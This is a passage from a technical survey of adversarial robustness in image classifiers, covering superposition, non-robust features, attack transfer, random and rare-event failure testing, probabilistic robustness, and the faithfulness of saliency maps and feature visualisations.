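The attack depends on the angles between features as well as their number, so an auditor would need to know both. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement above with one in which v₃ is (0.71, −0.71). The most efficient attack from feature 1 to feature 2 does not change feature 3 in the original arrangement, but works largely by lowering feature 3 in the altered one.

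### Toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared. They measured how vulnerable each network's reconstructions were to changes of about 10% of the input's length.

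The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 for attacks computed from the networks' known weights. With a more standard gradient attack, vulnerability still rose with superposition but dipped where the features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. The data changed along with the networks, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, in which case the real relationship would be stronger than the measured one.

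They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) replicates this result and shows that adversarially trained networks drop more features altogether. These networks may therefore gain part of their robustness by giving up features.

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task. Each input contains amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most. Because the correct label can be recomputed after any change, an attack counts only if it fools the network without altering the right answer. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then computes a score for each of k classes. If w_s and w_t are the directions of the source and target classes and W is the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden layer, the most efficient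 attack is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and the attack follows gradients.

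The tests that varied the amount of compression are more informative. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With only two dimensions in that layer, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Superposition can therefore create adversarial examples by itself, as Stevinson and colleagues claim, but they do not claim that it is necessary for vulnerability.

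### Image classifiers

Nobody knows a trained image classifier's features in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can estimate them. This is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the classifier. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of coefficients, then rebuilds the activations as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or limits nonzero coefficients, so the autoencoder rebuilds each image's activations from only a few directions. These directions are candidates for the classifier's features, but the classifier may not use them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones.

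Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features could rebuild its activations. They infer that robust classifiers have less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that reconstruction error is an indirect measure with untested confounds. For example, activations that vary in fewer directions are easier to rebuild whether or not any features overlap.

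Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many interfering features at once. But an autoencoder might respond the same way to any unfamiliar activations, and a one-step gradient attack raised the number only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed as a result.

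Stevinson and colleagues came closer to that experiment. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and varied its width. The last layer's weights contain one direction per class, so they could measure the overlaps without an autoencoder. For each successful attack, they compared the change in each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps. They left out the source and target classes, where agreement is guaranteed. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

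| Dimensions for ten classes | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When features overlap heavily, the overlap predicts the side effects of an attack well. The same trend appeared on three other image collections and in two other network designs. It also appeared without a narrow layer, when a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions.

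But robust accuracy hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width. Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that attacks do not succeed merely because a compressed network is worse overall. The results also count against the idea that overlap explains how vulnerable the classifier is, because mean overlap fell by four-fifths and attacks still succeeded about as often. Robust accuracy even fell as a share of clean accuracy, from 20% to 15%. Overlap in earlier layers might still be responsible. An auditor who measured overlap only in the last layer would learn which classes an attack disturbs but almost nothing about how easily it succeeds.

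### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition were the general cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction on several kinds of network. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share of a layer's total activation, then computed an effective number of features from the entropy of those shares. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. They measured superposition as this count divided by the number of neurons. In toy models where the true value was known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94.

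Adversarial training increased the number of features in some cases and reduced it in others. On simple image sets, the number as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones, but the late increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks short of capacity lose them.

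This result contradicts the version of the hypothesis in which a network must reduce superposition to become robust, but not the weaker claim that superposition is one of several sufficient causes of vulnerability. The measure counts features but does not record how they overlap, so the robust networks may have held more features at less harmful angles. The result also does not necessarily conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results. Their classifiers had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, a hard task for a network of that size, and Bereska and colleagues would expect fewer features after adversarial training on such tasks.

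### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An older account attributes the vulnerability to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a change within the limit set for the attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats could be both. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't penalize it for using the texture, so an attacker can add the texture to a picture of a dog to try to make the network classify it as a cat.

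To test this, they altered every CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, which made the features a person sees misleading, and accuracy was still 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The adversarial changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered images.

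Some adversarial examples contain no such patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues separated the two kinds by checking whether an attack on one network also affected copies trained from different random starting weights. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network barely affected the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. When they built attacks that would not affect the copies and trained a new network on the relabelled images, it was about as accurate as guessing. These attacks were also fragile, with 86% of the images returning to their original label after the random crops, flips and colour shifts used in training.

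### Why attacks transfer

Both accounts could explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. In support, they found that the original attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

Stevinson and colleagues propose that training on similar data leads networks to arrange their features at similar angles. They prove that if the arrangements in two of their linear networks differ only by a rotation, the same input changes are most efficient against both. This proof adds little, because the rotation cancels out and the two networks compute the same function. As *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out, networks that compute the same function share all their attacks on inputs, even if their internal representations differ.

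Their experiment is better evidence. When the evidence for different classes was statistically independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred together in a strong pattern, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% transferred. The pattern of overlaps in the image classifiers was also similar across training runs.

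Adversarially trained networks complicate the explanation based on non-robust features. Adversarial training should make a network rely less on these features, yet *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that simple attacks transfer better among adversarially trained classifiers than among ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same general features of the image, so an attack on those features works against many networks.

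### Telling the accounts apart

Superposition could also produce the result of the relabelling experiment, which seems to support the explanation based on data. In the three-feature example, the best attack on an input of class 1 mostly raises the irrelevant feature 2, but it also raises feature 3 and lowers feature 1 a little. A new network trained on such inputs with the label "3" could learn from the changes to the relevant features, 1 and 3. Gorton and Lewis offer a similar explanation but do not test it.

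A more decisive experiment would keep the training data fixed and reduce overlap throughout a network without lowering its accuracy. Robustness should rise if overlap is the main cause, and stay about the same if the cause is predictive but fragile patterns in the data. The nearly constant robust accuracy in the table above is only partial evidence against overlap, because it covers only the last layer. By contrast, *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that classifiers did better on robustness tasks when each dimension of their input features stood for a single concept, which suggests that overlap matters. But giving each dimension a single concept is not quite the same as removing overlap, since perpendicular features, which do not overlap, still mix several concepts in one dimension if they do not line up with the axes.

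The opposite experiment changes the data and keeps the network design. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 rose from 3.7% to 42.2%, as expected if the vulnerability comes from the data. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training, apparently because the new network still learned non-robust features from the filtered images. Comparing feature overlap in networks trained on the original and filtered images would show whether the gain at 3/255 came with a change in how the network stored its features.

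Another test is whether attacks made against one network also fool another. Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of photographs and found that the arrangement of the ten CIFAR-10 classes varied at random from run to run. If attacks still transfer between the networks from those runs, the angles between class directions cannot be the reason.

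## What random testing can and cannot rule out

Anyone who can run a network can feed it random inputs and count the errors, even though auditors cannot yet predict from feature overlap which images it will get wrong. Random testing requires no gradients or theory of how the network works, and it gives statistical guarantees about how often errors occur, for any network in any dimension.

### What a clean run shows

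Suppose a network misclassifies a randomly perturbed copy of an image with probability p. The chance that it classifies N independently perturbed copies correctly is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/N, and lower when p is larger. So if N independent trials produce no errors, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

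An error-free run of 50,000 trials therefore puts the failure probability below about 0.006%. The 20 million error-free trials on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres put it below about one in 6.7 million, even though there were errors close to the tested points. Getting below one in a million takes three million error-free trials, and getting below one in a billion takes three billion.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. A test with no failures under Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 gives no guarantee for noise of scale 0.2, or for blur. If each trial uses a different photograph, the failure probability p is also an average over photographs, so it can be below 0.006% even if the network misclassifies every noisy copy of one photograph in 20,000.

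### One boundary, two random tests

Suppose a 32×32 colour image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, and an auditor adds Gaussian noise of scale σ = 0.1. By the half-space relation, a noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−5), or about 2.9×10⁻⁷. In a million trials, the auditor should expect 0.29 failures, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.29), or about 0.75. An auditor who saw none would correctly conclude that the failure probability is below 3×10⁻⁶. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor would need just over ten million trials.

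Now suppose the auditor takes steps of length 1 in random directions instead. The boundary is 0.5 away, so a step crosses it only if the step's component toward the boundary is at least 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, a random unit step typically has a component of about 0.018 in any given direction, so 0.5 is 28 times the usual amount. The chance that this component exceeds t is at most e^(−nt²/2), where n is the dimension. For t = 0.5, the bound is e^(−n/8) = e^(−384), which is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. No feasible number of random steps is likely to find an error, even though a step of length 0.5 aimed straight at the boundary always reaches it.

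The Gaussian test is more likely to find an error only because its noise vectors are much longer, about 5.5 on average. A million trials without an error would give the same upper bound of 3×10⁻⁶ on the error probability in both tests, even though the true probabilities differ by more than 150 orders of magnitude.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Plain sampling wastes most of its effort on inputs that are nowhere near an error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method from 1951 called multi-level splitting, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It requires a score, s, that shows how close an input is to failing. They used the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. This is negative when the network is right, and it reaches zero at the decision boundary.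 The method then works as follows:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the image from the chosen distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a level, L₁, that the top tenth of the copies reach, and discard the rest.
3. Draw N copies, with replacement, from the survivors. This restores the number but leaves many duplicates.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, refusing any step that takes s below L₁. The rule for accepting the other steps keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to inputs with s ≥ L₁.
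5. Set a higher level, L₂, that the top tenth of the new copies reach, and continue until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}),

where K is the number of levels, counting the last one at zero.

In the Gaussian example above, the first six levels would lie at distances of about 0.13, 0.23, 0.31, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.475 towards the boundary. About 29% of the copies beyond the sixth level would be beyond the boundary at 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9×10⁻⁷. For a failure ten times rarer, this method would need one more level, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many trials.

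If the network has no failures, the levels keep rising indefinitely. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report an estimated failure probability of zero.

One experiment compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found a violation of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with ten billion samples per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, and splitting took about three seconds. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 properties.

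On images, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two, including on a network with about two million parameters trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. The method needed more random steps at each level for CIFAR-10 images than for MNIST digits, which have about a quarter as many dimensions. For the collision network, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per copy, so each level took about ten million runs of the network. The method is therefore worth using only when failures are too rare to measure with a plain sample of similar size.

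### When a small estimate is wrong

An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence than an estimate above zero, which comes with actual failures that anyone can check. Webb and colleagues note that the errors may occupy a region whose probability is below the chosen minimum, or even zero, and that an effective adversary could still find them. In one experiment they set the minimum at e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. In the earlier example, the probability that a random unit step crosses the boundary is below even that, although the boundary is only half a step away.

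The copies can also move towards the wrong failures. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) examines this problem in structural engineering, where splitting is called subset simulation. Because the method keeps the highest-scoring copies at each level, they move towards whichever failures look closest early on. If most of the failure probability lies elsewhere, beyond a dip in the score, the copies may never reach it, and the estimate will be too low. On a two-dimensional test function, the estimates from 100 runs of a closely related method fell into two clusters, depending on whether the run had found the main failure region. On a second function, almost no starting point led to the main failure region.

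Webb and colleagues' estimates varied very little over 30 runs, but they would also vary little if every run missed the same region. The comparison with plain sampling is better evidence, but it is unavailable for the rarest failures, where the method is most useful. An image classifier can have separate failure regions for different wrong labels, so the copies could move towards "cat" while most of the errors lie towards "dog". Running the method once for each wrong label would reduce this risk.

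To fix this, Kinnear and DiazDelaO start many separate climbs and keep each new one out of areas that earlier climbs have covered. To decide whether two points belong to the same hill, their method checks the score halfway between them. If the score is lower there than at both points, a valley separates them. This avoided the collapsed estimates on several of their test functions, but they have not tried it on neural networks.

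*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the score to measure how close an input lies to known failures in a space that a second network has learned. The researchers compared this method with classical subset simulation on 100 MNIST images, using a million random perturbations of each image to establish the true failure rate, which averaged 0.40%. SCARCE's estimates were within about 0.01 percentage points of that average on every version they reported. The classical method gave 0.96%, which shows that splitting can overestimate the failure rate as well as underestimate it. The researchers attribute this error to a badly set threshold.

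A failure rate of one in 250 is high enough, however, that ten thousand plain samples would produce about 40 failures and give a fairly good estimate of it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rates near one in a million. SCARCE also needs examples of failures before it can start. Its theoretical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This limits false alarms, but an auditor who wants to show that failures are rare needs a limit on how far the true probability can exceed the estimate.

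Some researchers compute guaranteed bounds on the failure probability instead of sampling. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) divides the problem into parts, bounds each one, and divides again wherever the bounds are too loose. *BaB-prob* (2025) divides the problem according to the values that enter the network's hidden units. These bounds account for every failure region, but they still depend on the input distribution the auditor assumes.

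### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement than worst-case robustness, which allows no error anywhere within the budget. Given a distribution D of changes within the budget and a tolerance κ, it requires that

P(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ κ, with δ drawn from D,

where y is the correct label. Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness for every D and every κ, but not the other way round. With random steps of length 1, the image in the earlier example satisfies the requirement for κ = 10⁻¹⁶⁶ and still has an error at distance 0.5.

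Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, the first benchmark for this property. They trained 229 networks of ten designs on seven image collections, using 13 training methods, and tested each network with both random noise and attacks. Some of the methods add random noise to the training images, and others are forms of adversarial training. A hybrid, AT-PR, trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 per coordinate. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

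| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Noisy copies labelled correctly, noise 0.03 | Noisy copies labelled correctly, noise 0.12 | Images with at most 1% errors, noise 0.03 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 89.8% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

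The four networks have similar accuracy with noise of 0.03, but two of them misclassify every image under attack. A high score for probabilistic robustness is therefore no evidence of worst-case robustness, even for the same network and images.

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that developers may have little practical need for the specialised methods. The table gives a reason to doubt this for mild noise. Its noise columns cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces their number. Multiplying each noise figure by the network's accuracy without noise gives a rough share of all noisy images that it labels correctly. At noise 0.03, this is about 93% for the network trained with uniform noise and 84% for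 the adversarially trained one. At noise 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with about 80% against 66%. Adversarial training also took ten times as long per pass through the data.

Uniform noise is a poor model of faults in a camera or a microscope. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied the same approach to images of bowel tissue in nine classes, using faults such as blur and changes in brightness. A ResNet-18 labelled 90.7% of the clean test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% for changes in colour saturation, 66% for poor focus and 40% for motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 41%. For a hospital, these figures are much more useful than a score of 98% under uniform noise.

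### Random faults or a deliberate adversary

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can tolerate some risk. A car maker will probably never have a vision network free of adversarial examples, and could not prove it if it did, but it still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Knowing the probability of failure helps with that decision, while knowing only that an error exists somewhere does not. They accept that the argument changes when there is "an explicit and effective adversary". The distance to the nearest error may then matter more than how common errors are.

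How much a low random failure rate matters depends on whether the inputs are produced independently of the classifier's mistakes. Sensor noise is independent of them. If each frame from a camera had an independent failure probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷, a camera taking 30 frames a second would produce one misread frame about every 32 hours, and an engineer could judge whether the rest of the system would cope with that. An attacker who has the gradient can make the same classifier fail on the first try, so the 32-hour figure does not apply. An attacker who submits random variations until one works falls between these two cases, and would need about 3.5 million attempts on average.

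Even without an adversary, someone has to choose the noise distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the lowest score across a set of distributions. They trained a flexible noise generator to make a fixed classifier fail as often as possible within the budget. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 99.3% of answers were correct under uniform noise, 86.5% under a learned distribution that could vary with the image's true label, and 6.3% under a projected gradient descent attack.

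Wang and colleagues also prove that if the set contains every distribution over the changes the budget allows, the lowest score equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most damaging change. The two kinds of robustness are therefore ends of a scale, and where an audit falls on it depends on how closely the noise may adapt to the classifier.

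Their measured scores may still be too high. A distribution that can vary with the image has more freedom than one that must be the same for all images, so its lowest possible score cannot be higher. But at a budget of 16/255, the measured score was 84.2% for the image-dependent distribution and 73.3% for the fixed one. The search evidently missed the worst image-dependent distribution, so an auditor cannot treat these scores as guaranteed minimums.

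### Whether samples can verify it

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that probabilistic robustness is "unverifiable from samples". No finite set of trials can prove that the failure probability is at most κ, because a network that fails more often could pass them all by luck. A tester can only report the conclusion with a probability, α, that it is wrong. Mu and Lim complain that the result is a probability about a probability, with two arbitrary settings, which makes networks hard to compare.

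The objection is correct if verification means certainty. But the same is true of a classifier's accuracy, which nobody calls unverifiable. Mu and Lim themselves use a test that controls the risk exactly. If k of N trials fail, it computes how likely k or fewer failures would be if the true probability were κ:

Σ C(N, i) κ^i (1 − κ)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

The tester calculates the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed in N random trials if the true failure probability were κ. If the result is at most α, the tester concludes that the failure probability is no more than κ. With no failures, the calculation reduces to (1 − κ)^N, from which the rule of three is derived. For κ = 1% and α = 5%, 299 trials without a failure are enough. According to Mu and Lim, an earlier group used 100 samples per image, which can support a bound of only about 3% at the same α.

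Testing takes far more trials when the true failure probability is close to the threshold. By the sample-size formula that Mu and Lim give, showing that a failure probability is below 1% takes about 570 trials if it is really 0.1%, but about 100,000 if it is really 0.9%. No number of trials can show that the probability is zero (κ = 0), because a run without failures can never distinguish zero from a sufficiently small probability. Samples can support a worst-case guarantee only with an additional mathematical argument, as in randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image.

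Mu and Lim prefer to measure what they call tower robustness, the probability that the network correctly labels a random neighbour of a random image. It needs no tolerance, and a simple average estimates it without bias. However, it no longer distinguishes a network that fails on 1% of the neighbours of every image from one that fails on all the neighbours of 1% of images.

A more serious difficulty is that the trials come from the auditor's own noise generator. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under that noise, but doesn't show whether the classifier will meet the same noise in use. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work leaves the assessor to justify the noise distribution with evidence from the application, and that this is often infeasible.

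## Whether pictures of a network's features are faithful to it

An auditor who cannot predict what noise a classifier will meet could examine its internals instead of sampling its inputs. The network's weights and activations are long lists of numbers, so researchers turn them into pictures. A saliency map marks the pixels of one image that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that strongly activates one part of the network, which researchers use to judge what that part responds to in general. These pictures help an audit only if they reflect what the network computes, and a picture can look convincing even when it does not.

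### How saliency maps are made

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S(x) is the network's score for a class such as "panda". The map has one entry per coordinate of the image. For the linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, the gradient is the list of weights, so every image has the same map. In a deep network, the map varies from image to image. Goodfellow and colleagues used much the same information to make a network label a picture of a panda "gibbon".

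Maps of raw gradients tend to look noisy. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several methods that modify them:

- Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the value of that coordinate.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
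- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values at the hidden units while it computes the gradient backwards through the network.
- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. Such a layer applies the same small filters at every position, and the grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. The method weights each channel by its average effect on the class score and adds the channels up, which gives a coarse map.

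### How feature visualisations are made

Feature visualisation needs no photograph to start from. Let f(x) be the activation of one neuron, the average activation of a channel, or the score for a class. The aim is to find

x* = arg max f(x),

the input that makes f as large as possible. A program starts from random noise, computes the gradient of f, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises f, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A gradient attack works in nearly the same way, except that it must stay close to an original image.

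In this plain form the method fails, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in their guide *Feature Visualization*. The result is an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns, which activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. To get recognisable pictures, researchers add regularisers, which steer the search towards more natural images. Olah and colleagues distinguish three families:

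- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They suppress genuine edges along with the noise.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that resemble real photographs, according to a second model trained on such photographs. They give the most realistic pictures, but a viewer cannot tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the second model.

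Many programs also adjust the strengths of wave patterns instead of individual pixels, which makes fine noise less likely to dominate. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, write this version of the problem as

q* = arg max f(η(q)),

where η converts a list of wave strengths, q, into an image. Each step replaces q with q + α∇f(r(η(q))), where α is the step size and r is a random shift, rotation or rescaling. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per picture, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

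Regularisers make sense for studying how a network handles ordinary photographs. But they are designed to remove strange patterns that affect the network strongly, and an auditor looking for adversarial weaknesses wants to find those patterns.

### Plausible pictures and faithful ones

A picture is plausible if it looks to a person like a sensible explanation, and faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Olah and colleagues give an example of a picture that was plausible but not faithful. The visualisation of one channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. But when they generated several pictures for the same channel, some had no eyes, and the photographs that activated the channel included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The channel responded mainly to fur texture.

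Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular saliency maps depend very little on the network they are supposed to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients maps still showed the bird in the photograph after much of the network had been randomised, although their positive and negative entries no longer matched the original ones. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

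*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the randomisation test's results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Even measuring faithfulness is difficult. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, paired each of four kinds of network with a saliency method suited to it and tested the pairs on images of semiconductor wafers. They deleted the pixels ranked highest in each saliency map and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. A vision transformer had the most faithful maps when they replaced the deleted pixels with zeros, but the order of the networks reversed when they used a blurred image instead. An auditor who reports that a map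 is faithful therefore has to state how the test removed the pixels.

### How a network can show any picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough examination of feature visualisations in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the picture of a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They showed that this is possible by building networks in which it happens.

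Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues add a detector, E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation process. They then add three more units:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C equals F, and A has the same activation as the feather unit. For an artificial image, E is 0, so B equals D, C is 0, and A has the same activation as the doughnut unit. With k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 1 produces A = 8, and an artificial image with F = 1 and D = 5 produces A = 5.

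Someone who visualises A starts from random noise, and none of the images produced during optimisation looks like a photograph. The gradient therefore always comes from the doughnut unit, and the optimiser produces a doughnut. The designer can make A's visualisation show a different picture by replacing D with a filter whose weights store that picture, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the Mona Lisa.

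They altered the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example. Its top-label accuracy on ImageNet test photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, a net loss of about 200 images in 50,000. The drop came from errors by the detector, which misclassified about 0.5% of its own test images. They also proved that, for any visualisation procedure that never produces a natural image, some network matches one unit on natural images and a different unit on every image the procedure produces.

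This is possible because a network is tested only on photographs, which are a tiny share of the images it accepts. It can behave in any way on the rest without changing its test score.

A second method works without a detector. Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 extra filters that stay inactive on natural images and switch on only when activations rise well above their natural range, as they usually do during visualisation. The pictures of all 512 channels in one layer then looked nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change. Adversarial training gave little protection, since the same method worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and lowered its accuracy only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

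An auditor with access to the weights could notice the extra parts, and the original feather and doughnut units would still have their true pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accept that any one trick is easy to detect once people know about it, but they expect its designers to respond with new ones. Bareeva and colleagues have since changed visualisations by retraining the existing weights, which adds no parts for an auditor to find. They also propose a defence.

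### Visualisations in ordinary networks

Most developers are not trying to deceive an auditor, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They tested this for ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They scaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. A cat photograph was about as similar there to a photograph of a flower or a pizza as to a cat visualisation. The similarity rose in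 the last third, which is unsurprising because the optimiser was maximising the output.

The mismatch continues past the early layers, where it could be harmless because those layers detect simple things such as edges and colours, into layers that researchers usually credit with detecting parts of objects. The unfamiliarity of visualisations alone doesn't explain it. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of things outside the network's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of thing still produced much more similar responses than a visualisation and a photograph of its class.

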